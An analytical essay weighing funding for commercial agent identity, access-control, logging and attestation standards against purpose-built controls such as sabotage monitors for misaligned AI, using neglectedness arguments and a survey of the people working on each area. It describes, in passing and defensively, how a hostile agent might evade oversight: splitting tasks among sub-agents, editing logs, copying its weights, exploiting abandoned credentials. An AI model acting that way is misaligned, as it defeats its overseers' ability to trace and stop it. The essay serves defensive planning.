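# Building Catastrophic-Risk Controls on Commercial Security Infrastructure

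## The neglectedness rule and the security products it seems to exclude

Commercial security infrastructure is the products and standards that companies use to control who can do what on their computer systems, and to find out afterwards who did it. Companies first bought it for human users and ordinary programs, and many are now extending it to AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. People who work on catastrophic risk from AI disagree about whether this infrastructure deserves their effort. It might help contain misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. But companies already pay for it, and according to a common rule of thumb, the neglectedness heuristic, extra effort does more good where few others are working.

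The disagreement affects how someone with a fixed budget would spend it. Suppose a foundation can pay two security engineers for two years. They could work on agent identity, the credentials that let a system tell which AI agent made a request and for whom. The standards are still unsettled. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) describes the problem as a recurring theme at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also working on it and accepts comments from anyone on a rolling basis through the NCCoE project page *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. If the two engineers improved a standard and vendors adopted it, every company that bought a product following the standard would get the improvement.

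Alternatively, the foundation could have them build a monitor that checks what AI agents do inside a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models) for signs of sabotage. This purpose-built tool would have few or no ordinary customers.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The advice to prefer the monitor comes from a framework from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where time and money do the most good. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, an offshoot of the charity evaluator GiveWell that later became Open Philanthropy and is now the funder Coefficient Giving. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) wrote that the group was looking for causes where philanthropic funding was unusually low relative to their importance and tractability. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014,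 according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours later published it.

That version uses three quantities, which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* sets out. Importance, or scale, is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Tractability, or solvability, is the fraction of the problem that doubling current effort would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem gets now. Their product is the good that one extra person or one extra dollar does.

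A made-up example shows how much the third quantity matters. Suppose solving a problem would produce 1,000 units of good, and doubling the effort on it would solve 5% of it. If the world spends $10 million a year on the problem, another $10 million buys 50 units. If the world spends $1 billion, the same 50 units cost another $1 billion, so each additional dollar does a hundredth as much good. This assumes that funders take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less.

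80,000 Hours scores a problem's neglectedness by annual spending, full-time staff and active supporters, and uses whichever measure shows the most resources. It puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and on factory farming at less than $100 million.

It is harder to decide whose money to count, and the choice makes a large difference for security products. Karnofsky's early wording referred to philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) gives a wider test, in which the funder prefers causes that get less attention from donors, businesses and governments. Agent identity could look neglected under the older wording, if few charities fund it, but crowded under the newer one, because software vendors are building products for it.

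80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, meaning the work of groups consciously focused on the problem. It accounts for indirect effort, such as a company solving an adjacent problem for profit, by lowering the solvability score, because other people will already have tried many of the promising approaches. The result therefore depends heavily on how the problem is worded. Many people work directly on "securing companies' AI agents", but far fewer work directly on "stopping misaligned AI from causing a catastrophe", and under the second wording the identity vendors would not be counted because their effort is indirect. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it.

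In ordinary use, the rule still counts against commercial security. One check 80,000 Hours suggests is whether there is any reason to expect that markets won't solve the problem. Its career guide *AI security* calls security a crowded market in which very few firms work on controlling AI systems or defending against state attackers, and it encourages founders to build what the market will not. But neither 80,000 Hours nor Coefficient Giving treats the rule as a ban. Coefficient Giving says that a cause need not be neglected for it to fund work there, and that donors who know a crowded field well can often find specific places where money still matters.

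### One request through the commercial base

The products at issue fall into four groups: identity, access control, logging and confidential computing. A single request passes through all four groups. This discussion calls the products and their standards the commercial base.

A bank might have an AI agent that helps its engineers maintain software. One engineer finds that a faulty import has deleted the postcodes from thousands of customer addresses, and asks the agent to restore them. To do this, the agent has to change the production database, the live copy that the bank's branches and apps rely on.

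The agent must first prove what it is. In a well-run bank, it has its own entry in the bank's identity system, separate from the engineer's. When the agent's program starts, an identity service checks its properties, such as which machine it is running on, and issues a short-lived certificate. One framework for this is SPIFFE. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the standards under consideration for a NIST demonstration with commercially available products. A second credential, usually an OAuth 2.0 token, records that the agent is acting for this engineer. The database's gateway checks both credentials.

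Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, call these two credentials workload identity and delegated identity. They point out that the workload credential proves that a trusted process is making the request but does not guarantee what the process will do next. Many companies do not even give agents their own credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. People also hand an agent their own password, which NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes as common. If the engineer did this, the bank's records would suggest that she had edited the addresses herself.

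Companies pay for much of this layer to fight fraud. Banks and retailers want to keep thieves out of accounts, and they want evidence when a customer disputes a transaction. NIST singles out financial transactions and the sharing of health information as areas that need non-repudiation, meaning proof strong enough that a party cannot later deny having acted. AI shopping agents add the risk of fraudulent purchases made by agents. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson told a 2026 industry conference that legal protection against such purchases currently comes from credit card regulations. Whoever bears the loss has a reason to pay for proof of who authorised the purchase.

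Now that the bank knows who is asking, its access-control system decides whether to allow the change. The policy might let this agent edit the address table for this engineer's team, limit how many rows it can edit at once, and forbid it to delete anything. This follows the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the permissions its task needs. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the second should receive narrower permissions than the first. The system allows requests that fit the policy and either refuses all others or holds them until a person approves.

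Employers buy access control largely to guard against misuse and mistakes by their own staff, such as a clerk looking up a neighbour's balance, a departing salesman downloading the client list, or someone with too many permissions accidentally wiping a server. Auditors also ask for it, to confirm that the person who can alter the accounts is not the person who signs them off. Agents can make bigger mistakes, and make them faster. NIST warns that an agent with broad access may use unexpected tools and delete entire datasets or codebases. It is not obvious how narrow an agent's permissions should be, because agents are meant to work without anyone writing out their steps in advance. Booth and colleagues put this to their reviewers as an open question.

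The gateway then records each command in an audit log, along with whether the policy allowed it, the agent's identity, the engineer's identity and the time. A careful bank sends a copy straight to separate storage that the agent has no permission to write to. It may also chain the entries by including in each one a short mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so that any later deletion breaks the chain. Security staff search the log for odd patterns or review it after something goes wrong.

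Compliance requirements sustain the market for security logging. The payment card industry's security standard and US health privacy rules both require organisations to record activity on systems that hold protected data, and a company that cannot reconstruct a breach will face trouble with its regulator and insurer. NIST now wants comparable records for agents. Its ten design tenets for agent identity systems, published in October 2026, require a tamper-evident trail that the agent cannot alter, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

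All of this assumes that the program identified as the bank's agent is the version the bank reviewed. If the bank rents its servers from a cloud company, an intruder or a dishonest administrator there might alter the program or read its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor encrypt a protected region of memory, which the machine's operator should then be unable to read or change.

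When the program loads, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed evidence is called attestation. The bank compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version and releases the database password only if they match. An attestation stored with the log lets an investigator establish which code was running when the postcodes changed. Attestation does not show whether the code was any good, or what an AI model will do when that code runs it.

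The buyers here are organisations that need to keep information secret while using it on computers someone else controls. A hospital may want to analyse patient records in the cloud without exposing them to the cloud company. A law firm may want to send confidential papers to an AI model that another company hosts. The supplier can also need protection, as when an AI developer installs its model in a customer's data centre and does not want the customer to copy it.

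### Catastrophic-risk controls and the insider comparison

The bank buys these products for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. A catastrophic-risk control is meant to stop an AI system, or a person using one, from causing very large-scale harm, even if the system works against the control. That last condition is the hardest to meet. A log that an agent could edit might be good enough for tracing honest mistakes, but it would be nearly worthless against an agent that wanted to hide what it had done.

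One example is an approval gate at a frontier developer. Agents there write and run code that goes into training the next model, and the gate holds any change to the training process or the monitoring software until a person approves it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls such systems oversight layers. It classes them, along with rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, as most useful against misuse or misalignment. Both are types of what the paper calls agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it interacts with the world. The paper compares training the model to teaching people to drive, and infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras.

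Another example is a restriction on moving model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Someone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards, and 80,000 Hours lists an AI copying its own weights elsewhere as one way it could gain power. The developer could cap how much data leaves the machines holding the weights, and require two people to authorise any exception. The same cap would slow a foreign spy, a bribed employee and a misaligned model.

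That overlap is why security specialists often think of an AI agent inside a company as an insider. An insider threat is harm done by a person or program that already has authorised access. Like an employee, the agent doesn't need to break in, because the company has given it credentials, shown it internal documents and assigned it work. Each step of a sabotage attempt might also pass for ordinary work, since repairing a database and corrupting one can involve the same login and very similar commands. NIST says that even under strict limits, an agent may gain more privileges by exploiting vulnerabilities or finding abandoned credentials.

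Companies have long defended against human insiders with narrow permissions, separated duties and records that the suspect cannot rewrite, and they get most of these defences from commercial security infrastructure. But an AI might, as 80,000 Hours notes, have wider access than any single employee and act faster than people can intervene, so the comparison between AI and human insiders has limits.

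### Where the two sides part

Both sides can accept everything in the bank's story. A supporter of the neglectedness rule will say that the bank would have bought its identity system anyway, and that the foundation's two engineers should build what no bank will ever buy. Someone who favours shaping the base will answer that the sabotage monitor needs a source of information about which agent did what, and a way to stop that agent. The two sides disagree on three questions.

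1. Do controls on misaligned AI depend on the commercial base? An approval gate has to identify the agent and sit on a path that the agent cannot avoid. If it can only do so through ordinary identity and access-control products, then the gate and the products are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is present, and a count of the money already going into the products misses part of their value. If a developer can build the gate with its own credentials and its own log, the case for working on the commercial versions is much weaker.

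2. Is the base strong enough? Its makers designed it for fraudsters, careless staff and auditors. NIST acknowledges that present standards and technology do not fully meet its own ten tenets, as Biometric Update reports, and those tenets are for ordinary business use. A gap of this kind could mean that useful improvements are waiting for someone to make them. It could also mean that the foundations will not hold against a capable system that is working against them, however much anyone improves the standards.

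3. Can outsiders change the base more readily than they can get their own tools adopted? This is a question about counterfactual impact, the difference an effort makes compared with what would have happened without it. NIST's concept paper on agent identity drew more than 600 responses, so the foundation's engineers would be two voices in a large crowd, and vendors might have reached the same standard without them. The monitor would have no such crowd around it, but 80,000 Hours cautions newcomers to AI security that whatever they build may not get much use. Some of the difference depends on how many others have to join in. Chan and colleagues observe that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas an oversight layer can help the first company that installs it.

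## The case for funding what customers will not pay for

A bank buys security until another dollar of protection no longer saves it a dollar of losses. It has no business reason to spend more, even if that would make a catastrophe less likely, because most of the harm would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. A donor who cares about those people values catastrophic-risk controls far more than the market does. According to 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), donors should look for such differences in values. If a donor cares about an outcome K times as much as society does, then, all else equal, money spent on it should do K times as much good, by the donor's standards, as money spent elsewhere.

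The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, accepts that leading AI developers have some incentive to stop people misusing their models, but thinks rapid progress will probably bring risks that industry has too little incentive to solve. On this view, the foundation with two security engineers to place should look for work that matters a great deal to the public but that no buyer cares much about.

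### What the next dollar is worth

How much good the missing money would do depends on how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, proposed that in a field containing many different problems, progress grows roughly with the logarithm of the resources people have put in. In symbols:

progress = w ln R

Here R is spending, ln is the natural logarithm, and w is a multiplier for how important the field is and how readily money produces results in it. The value of the next dollar is the slope of this curve, w/R. Doubling spending adds the same value, w ln 2 (about 0.69w), whether the field starts from a million dollars or a billion.

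Suppose two invented fields have the same w, but one has $50 million in funding and the other has $10 billion. The next dollar is worth w/50,000,000 in the small field and w/10,000,000,000 in the large one, so it does 200 times as much good in the small field. A more realistic grant of $1 million adds about 0.0198w to the small field and 0.0001w to the large one, so it does about 198 times as much good in the small field.

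The evidence that returns are logarithmic is suggestive. If they are, output should rise linearly when resources grow exponentially. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the US has risen roughly linearly while spending on drug research grew exponentially, though he allows that the exhaustion of easy discoveries may not fully explain this. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher inferred a similar law for science in 1978 from the steady pace of first-rate discoveries.

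The law is least reliable at the very start and very end of a field, and work on controlling misaligned AI is near its start. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields but behaviour closer to a square root in young ones. If both hypothetical fields followed a square-root curve with the same multiplier, the small field's advantage would fall from 200-fold to about 14-fold, which is still large.

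The assumption of equal w is harder to defend. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* offers some support, arguing that tractability varies by a factor of only 100 to 1,000 among the problems people spend time analysing. The 80,000 Hours scale for neglectedness covers a factor of a million, so differences in neglectedness can outweigh differences in tractability, but they don't have to. A crowded field could still be 200 times as tractable as an empty one, which would wipe out the advantage in the example.

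### Chaver's survey of security for transformative AI

To use the formula, a donor needs to know roughly how much effort each kind of security work already gets. Abbey Chaver's *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* provides rough numbers. Chaver, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, identified the main lines of security work relevant to global catastrophic risk and compared them with the investment and attention each receives. Chaver arrived at the headcounts by listing organisations and estimating how many people at each contribute to relevant projects. The survey leaves out work that relies on heavy machine-learning research, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models.

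Five problems made the shortlist:

- keeping AI models confidential and free from tampering;
- authorisation systems that prevent misuse;
- secure compute verification, which means checking that large computing jobs comply with laws or agreements;
- protocols for using the labour of AI systems that nobody can fully trust;
- preventing, detecting and responding to rogue deployments, in which an AI runs without its developer's oversight.

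Chaver estimates that about 120 people have done significant work on these problems with existential risk in mind, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full time. The table below gives the estimates by area, with separate rows for confidentiality and tampering. SL5 in the table is the highest of five security levels that the research organisation RAND defined for AI developers, and is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

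| Area | Examples of the work | People | On the shortlist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights and algorithms | Implementing SL5; security regulation for AI developers | 30–40 | Yes |
| Tampering with models | Filtering training data; studying how someone might sabotage development | 30–50 | Yes |
| Authorisation against misuse | Customer checks and licences; safeguards in chips | 2–10 | Yes |
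| Compute verification | Confirming in the data centre which tasks are running | 20–30 | Yes |
| Untrusted AI labour | Fine-grained permissions and identity for AI workers; monitoring AIs inside a developer | 5–15 | Yes |
| Rogue deployments | Watching network boundaries and compute use; response plans; secure logs of misaligned behaviour | 1–5 | Yes |
| Red-teaming, or attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses (apparent row) | | 200 | No |
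| Tests of AI hacking ability | Benchmarks; decoy systems that attract AI agents | 70–80 | No |
| Recognising incidents in the wild | Reporting frameworks for victims and AI developers | 5–10 | No |
| Critical infrastructure | Rewriting code in safer programming languages | 150–200 | No |
| AI-generated code | Mathematical proofs of correctness; automated testing | 120–150 | No |
| Trustworthy information | Watermarks; proof of where digital evidence came from; identity management that withstands AI | 150–200 | No |

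The shortlisted rows add up to between 88 and 150 people, which fits the overall estimate of 120. More than half of them work on theft and tampering. The two rows that deal most directly with misaligned AI are untrusted labour and rogue deployments, which together have only 6 to 20 people.

Chaver sets aside red-teaming, tests of AI hacking ability and critical infrastructure as important but relatively well resourced. "Well resourced" here means tens or hundreds of people, which is small by the security industry's standards. Chaver also leaves incident recognition off the shortlist, even though only 5 to 10 people work on it, so the choice did not depend on size alone.

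The row on untrusted AI labour matters most for the foundation's decision. It covers permissions and identity for AI workers, which the identity vendors also sell, and its 5 to 15 people include those working on monitoring inside AI developers. If ten people work in this area and about 175 work on critical infrastructure, then under the logarithmic formula, one more person is worth about 17 times as much in this area as in critical infrastructure, given equal w. The neglectedness rule could therefore justify funding agent identity, so long as the work was about AI workers that might be hostile.

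But Chaver's 5 to 15 people are only those who advance agent identity with regard to existential risk, so a vendor's engineers could spend years on permissions for AI agents and not be counted. The many responses to NIST's concept paper show that the field as a whole is larger. The last row of the table includes another part of identity work, in its count of 150 to 200 people concerned with watermarks and digital evidence. The estimate is good evidence that few people design permissions with sabotage in mind, but the survey did not try to determine how much of the ordinary work would serve the same purpose.

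Chaver also predicts that work on securing systems against rogue AI is "highly unlikely" to happen outside the AI safety community. If so, a donor in that community who declines to fund the work cannot count on it happening elsewhere. Some evidence suggests the prediction is too strong. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on AI agents whose ten principles begin with least privilege, traceable identity and auditability, and also include interruptibility and human oversight. Its steering committee includes an official from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But the committee also includes Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI safety researcher, and publishing principles is much easier than building a monitor, so the prediction may still hold for the engineering.

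Chaver describes the investigation as relatively shallow and the conclusions as personal opinions, not the position of Coefficient Giving. The estimates in the table count contributors without adjusting for how much time each gives. They probably miss independent and non-public research, which could matter a lot for permissions and monitoring because frontier developers' security staff may do that work without announcing it. 80,000 Hours is generally wary of very low counts and, unless someone has searched thoroughly, assumes that at least $1 million is already going to a problem, because even obscure problems tend to attract somebody.

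We can't infer w from a small headcount, and Chaver gives reasons on both sides. Security problems are well defined, and many of the techniques already exist. The work also depends less on how AI systems are built than interpretability does. On the other hand, a truly superintelligent AI might evade any protection, and the cost of good security or the ease of manipulating people might make the effort intractable. Tighter security could also increase other dangers, such as the concentration of power. Chaver thinks these objections are reasonable.

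### Where startups fit

Funders can support work that customers will not pay for without avoiding companies. Chaver describes a sequence in which a policy research group defines a problem, a technical organisation develops a usable solution, and industry then adopts it through sales, standards, open-source software or regulation. Policy research is the most mature of these stages, but many of the resulting proposals have no organisation outside the AI developers to build them.

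Startups could fill some of that gap, and Chaver would like to see more of them, partly because a startup makes no money unless it persuades people to use its product. That support is conditional, because what the market wants now can fall well short of SL5. A startup makes sense where small improvements in security are valuable in themselves and early adoption makes the eventual solution cheaper or more effective. A company selling better permissions for today's coding agents might meet both conditions if the same design could later restrain a more capable agent, but a company whose product customers would have to replace would not.

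Where those conditions don't hold, Chaver suggests other structures. A non-profit research organisation can develop technology and give it away. A consultancy can build a prototype to a client's specification, and policymakers can then see that the idea works before there is a market for it.

### Work that would happen anyway

Commercial demand also affects how long a donor's contribution lasts. 80,000 Hours advises people choosing a problem to ask how likely someone else is to step in if they don't. For agent identity, that may be very likely. If vendors would have fixed a flaw in a standard nine months later without the foundation's two engineers, the foundation has gained nine months of better security. That could be worth having, particularly if something dangerous happens during those months, but it is much less than the full value of the fix.

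Under the logarithmic formula, such a lead can fade quickly. Cotton-Barratt notes that the average value of research is the wrong measure for a donor, because research that nobody does now will probably get done later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that total spending in a field has reached $100 million and grows by half every year, and a donor adds $10 million today. The donation initially puts the field about 0.095w ahead of where it would have been. The lead falls to 0.043w after two years and 0.013w after five, because others have by then funded most of the same opportunities. If total spending had otherwise stayed at $100 million, the lead would have remained 0.095w.

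80,000 Hours expects commercial demand for AI security to rise as the leading companies grow and new security policies take effect. If it is right, the effect of a contribution to the commercial base will fade faster than today's spending suggests. Nobody else may ever build the sabotage monitor, so its effect could last, but only if a developer uses it.

This reasoning treats improvements as interchangeable. It applies better to a bug fix or a missing feature than to a design choice that would be hard to reverse once thousands of products relied on it.

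### How paying customers change a product

A company that sells to ordinary customers and also works on catastrophic risk may gradually put its customers' needs ahead of that work, so a donor might not avoid the dilemma by backing one.

Suppose a startup builds the sabotage monitor and sells it to two frontier developers, with few others to sell to. Then a bank offers a contract worth more than both existing ones, provided the monitor can also detect leaks of customer data and produce reports for auditors. The startup would be foolish to refuse, so its engineers spend the next year on those features. Other banks sign up, and investors question the continued work on sabotage because no bank has mentioned it. The company may end up with a good compliance product that has barely improved at detecting sabotage.

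Even frontier developers might push vendors to prioritise convenience. *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, a follow-up to Chaver's survey on Coefficient Giving's newsletter, describes their security teams as wanting more security while trying not to slow down development. A monitor that delayed every change to a training run by a few hours could be safer and still lose to a faster one.

It is uncertain how strong this drift would be in practice, since the argument rests on incentives and depends heavily on who the first customers are. Chaver's caution about the gap between market demand and SL5 supports this argument, though it concerns what startups can sell at the outset more than how they change later. A founder could resist the drift by writing the original purpose into the company's charter or finding investors who share it. A non-profit would avoid pressure from the bank, but it would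 have funders to please and would lose the discipline of having to make something that people will use.

### Who should do which job

The foundation's engineers may be harder to replace than its money. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety is short of people with security experience, and that those who combine deep security experience with a real understanding of modern AI systems are among the hardest to find. Chaver sees a similar shortage of mid-career security engineers who have worked at AI developers, large cloud companies or national security agencies.

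An identity vendor that advertises for an engineer who knows access control will get applicants, and it doesn't need one who also worries about AI sabotage. If someone with both qualities takes the job, the vendor gains a little over hiring the next-best applicant, while the sabotage monitor may lose the only person who could have led it. This comparison favours the monitor even when the vendor's product is more useful overall, because what matters is how much difference this person makes in each place.

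Two facts weaken the argument. First, the pool can grow. 80,000 Hours says most people would find it much easier to pick up the necessary AI knowledge than to build the security skills, so a vendor's engineer could move into AI safety fairly quickly. Second, Chaver lists standards development among the skills in short supply, so at least some of the scarce people would be well placed on a standards committee, provided they worked on the parts that concern catastrophe and left the rest to the vendors.

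### Criticisms of the heuristic and replies to them

The neglectedness rule has had many critics inside effective altruism, some of whom argue from the behaviour of other funders. If every donor had the same values and information, and always gave where the next dollar would do the most good, money would flow into the best causes until the next dollar did equal good in each. Among funded causes, size would then be no guide to where the next dollar should go, and the causes with no money would be the worst.

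Real donors don't behave this neatly, but their choices may still reflect something they know. Perhaps security vendors have looked into detecting AI sabotage and concluded that nobody can do it reliably. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglectedness is a useful sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, and it names a difference in values as an important reason of this kind. This reply works well for catastrophic risk, since vendors have an obvious reason to ignore harm that their customers will not pay to prevent. It is a weaker reply to the possibility that the vendors are right about the technology. There, 80,000 Hours can appeal only to the value of finding out whether a problem that nobody has tried is easier than it looks.

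The value of the next opportunity is also hard to measure, so people tend to use money and staff, which are easier to count, as a stand-in. Oesterheld (2020) argues that it is difficult to infer from past investment what further resources would achieve. Two fields with the same budget can have very different returns to further funding.

Returns might even increase for a while. Early money in a research field may go on equipment, training and basic methods, so that later money achieves more. Some tasks also need two people, and the first person achieves nothing on them alone. 80,000 Hours replies that both theory and evidence make diminishing returns the norm for whole problem areas, and that increasing returns are more likely inside a single organisation. Defenders add that returns cannot keep increasing forever, because a method that saved lives ever more cheaply at any scale would soon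 have saved everyone. Both replies are reasonable for a field the size of global health, but they are less convincing for a group of 5 to 15 people, which is no bigger than many single organisations.

Thresholds are an extreme case. A campaign for a new law may achieve nothing until it wins over a majority of legislators, and then reach its goal all at once. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, yet raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have made almost no difference, because distributing a vaccine to billions of people costs far more.

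The usual defence is that funders seldom know where the threshold is. Suppose a problem might take anything from $1 million to $1 billion to solve, and each tenfold step within that range is equally likely to contain the true cost. Spending $10 million then gives a one-in-three chance of success, $100 million gives two in three, and $1 billion makes it certain. Although the work either succeeds or fails, its expected return rises with the logarithm of spending, as Cotton-Barratt argues it often should for problems of unknown difficulty. The defence fails when the funder knows roughly where the threshold is, as with the vaccine. A monitor that is useless until it covers every route an agent could take would be another such case, and a donor should either pay for all of it or find others who will.

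The criticism most relevant to commercial security concerns how a donor words the problem. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* makes a version of this criticism in its title. A commenter on *Everything is neglected* goes further, arguing that a crowded field can create opportunities. In the commenter's example, GiveWell could do so much good by comparing health charities only because others had already researched global health so thoroughly.

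Defenders can answer that we should define the problem more narrowly and apply the rule again. 80,000 Hours asks only that people use the same definition when they assess scale and neglectedness, so that nobody combines the importance of all cybersecurity with the small number of people working on one part of it. Chaver's table already defines problems more narrowly, which is how it came to list identity for AI workers as neglected. A foundation could narrow the problem further and fund the parts of an agent identity standard that matter only if the agent is hostile, such as what happens when it tries to pass its permissions to a copy of itself. Ordinary customers may not pay for those parts, even though they will buy the product that contains them.

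## The case for shaping the commercial base early

People who want to shape the commercial base see it as a way to protect many companies at once, including those that would never ask for protection against a hostile agent.

The argument has four premises:

1. Controls on misaligned AI need identity, logs, permissions and isolation in the places where agents run.
2. These will mostly be the ones that the market supplies and AI developers install anyway.
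3. Their design is cheaper to change before standards and habits settle.
4. Developers seldom deploy tools that do not fit them.

If all four premises are true, today's products will limit what later controls can do, and outsiders can easily raise that limit only for a while. If any one of them were false, there would be an easier course. If controls could run without identity and logs, a funder could ignore the commercial base. If frontier developers wrote their own versions, better commercial ones would not reach the most dangerous systems. If designs stayed easy to change, it would make sense to wait until people knew more about how misaligned agents behave. And if developers readily installed separate tools, the foundation's two engineers could build the best sabotage monitor they can, with its own identity system and log.

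### What controls need where agents run

An agent could split a harmful task among several sub-agents so that none of them does anything suspicious alone. To see the whole task, an investigator has to trace each sub-agent to the agent that created it. Chan and colleagues point out that an OAuth token can't show this, because it works with one service and does not record which agent launched which. An agent ID could record this. It would also let an operator act against one agent and leave the rest running.

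Their oversight layer combines a monitor that detects when someone should intervene with an interface for doing so. Neither works well if the agent has borrowed a person's login, because the records then name that person instead of the agent, and nobody can correct them afterwards. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains login standards, calls this practice the most pressing security threat to agent systems today.

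US government guidance for frontier developers recommends similar measures. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that breach the operator's limits. (Federal agencies must now call AI "super intelligence".) According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include least-privilege access, a short list of permitted network connections that all pass through a monitored gateway, and a way to stop an agent quickly. The three agencies say that they drew on existing cybersecurity practice, but that agents raise new problems.

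The guidance is good evidence that people who plan for uncontrolled agents turn first to permissions, isolation and monitoring. It is weaker evidence about where developers will get these controls, since a developer could follow all ten practices with software it wrote itself.

### Why the market will supply most of it

Vendors other than the frontier developers are already extending ordinary products to agents. NIST reports that companies and identity vendors agree agents need their own identifiers and credentials. It also reports that many vendors are building registries, delegation tools and policy tools for agents. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, told a 2026 conference that specialists disagree about whether to adapt existing standards or write new ones. Biometric Update reports that more of them want to adapt existing standards. NIST also plans to finish its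 agent identity project with a guide that includes examples built from commercially available technology, which would steer buyers towards the same products.

Some AI safety researchers propose a similar approach. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design from a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI developers, standards bodies and industry. (Hadfield also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues.) Each agent would register with an independent registry and receive an identifier that works like a car's licence plate. A shop dealing with the agent could ignore the identifier, check that it exists, or ask the registry for details such as which AI model the agent uses and what its owner has authorised. If the agent caused harm, investigators could use the registry to find a legally responsible person. The three researchers think companies could begin by adopting existing and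 proposed standards, without a new law or government body.

Apart, which runs AI safety hackathons and fellowships, makes a more financial case in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*. It contrasts more than $67 billion a year of investment in AI development with $250 million for AI safety, and urges people in AI safety to tap the larger market. It sees commercial opportunities in access control for companies that deploy AI and monitoring for companies that want to catch malicious use of their models.

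A commenter asked whether the $67 billion already included a lot of work on security, monitoring, data protection and oversight, since most of the AI work at their own job was of that kind. The reply fully conceded the point and said the main claim was that AI safety makes too little use of commercial markets.

The exchange supports the claim that the market will supply the commercial base, but it undermines the comparison that opened the post. If 1% of the $67 billion went to security and monitoring, that would be $670 million, more than two and a half times the figure for AI safety. Neither person estimated the actual share. The commenter also described only one workplace, where "security" may have had little to do with an AI working against its operator.

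Chan and colleagues raise a related doubt, as they are unsure whether the market will provide as much oversight as society needs. They expect strong incentives to build oversight layers, because agents are more usable when someone can catch their mistakes. But they point to social media companies, which have not given users fine control over how much sensational content they see, perhaps because such content brings in advertising money. An AI company might likewise hesitate to let customers restrict purchases or other activities that it profits from.

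Supporters can treat this as a reason to get involved. If the market supplied every feature that controls need, the foundation's engineers would have nothing to add. The argument therefore depends on the market installing the product but leaving out something important.

### Before standards and habits settle

The best-known example of the risk of waiting is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange information about how to reach one another. BGP has no built-in way to verify this information, so any network can claim to have a route to any other. In 2008, as Chan and colleagues recount, a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally sent out routing information that took YouTube down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a version with verifiable routes, because a network that leaves a common protocol early risks losing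 traffic and benefits only once enough others have switched.

The same could happen with agent identity. Suppose thousands of companies adopt credentials that have no field recording which agent launched which. A vendor that later adds the field gains little until the other systems its customers deal with can read it. Adding it while the standard is still a draft might take a few months of committee argument, whereas adding it afterwards could mean changing products at every company that uses the credentials.

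Some opportunities may close because agents improve. Chan and colleagues suggest giving AI agents their own separate routes into online services, called agent channels. A service under attack from misbehaving agents could close its agent channel and stay open to people. When Chan and colleagues wrote, agents struggled with websites designed for people, so a simpler route would have attracted them. The researchers warned that agents might soon manage without one, which would make the work time-sensitive. By August 2026, Hadfield and colleagues had cited a report by the internet company Cloudflare that requests from AI agents had risen by more than 1,700%. Many of those agents must be using routes that already exist, so part of this opportunity has probably gone.

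Identity and logging standards appear to be less settled. Galluzzo said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when NIST starts a project like the one on agent identity. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking the public what information an agent's identity should contain. The FIDO Alliance, which develops passwordless login standards, is working on ways to give an agent its own authenticator tied to its user's identity, and NIST describes that work as in its early phases. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST will revise its main guidance on responding to security incidents and may update its guidance on managing logs. It plans to set up a community of outside experts to inform this work.

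These openings do not last long. NIST went from open questions in February to ten published tenets in October, so someone who spent those eight months hiring a standards expert would have missed the first round. Early work is also riskier than late work in one way, because nobody yet knows exactly what a capable, misaligned agent will do. A design based on a wrong guess would be as hard to remove as one that vendors adopted carelessly. Chan and colleagues recommend procedures for updating agent infrastructure effectively, which may be the safest request while so much is unknown.

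### Luthien's plan to earn adoption

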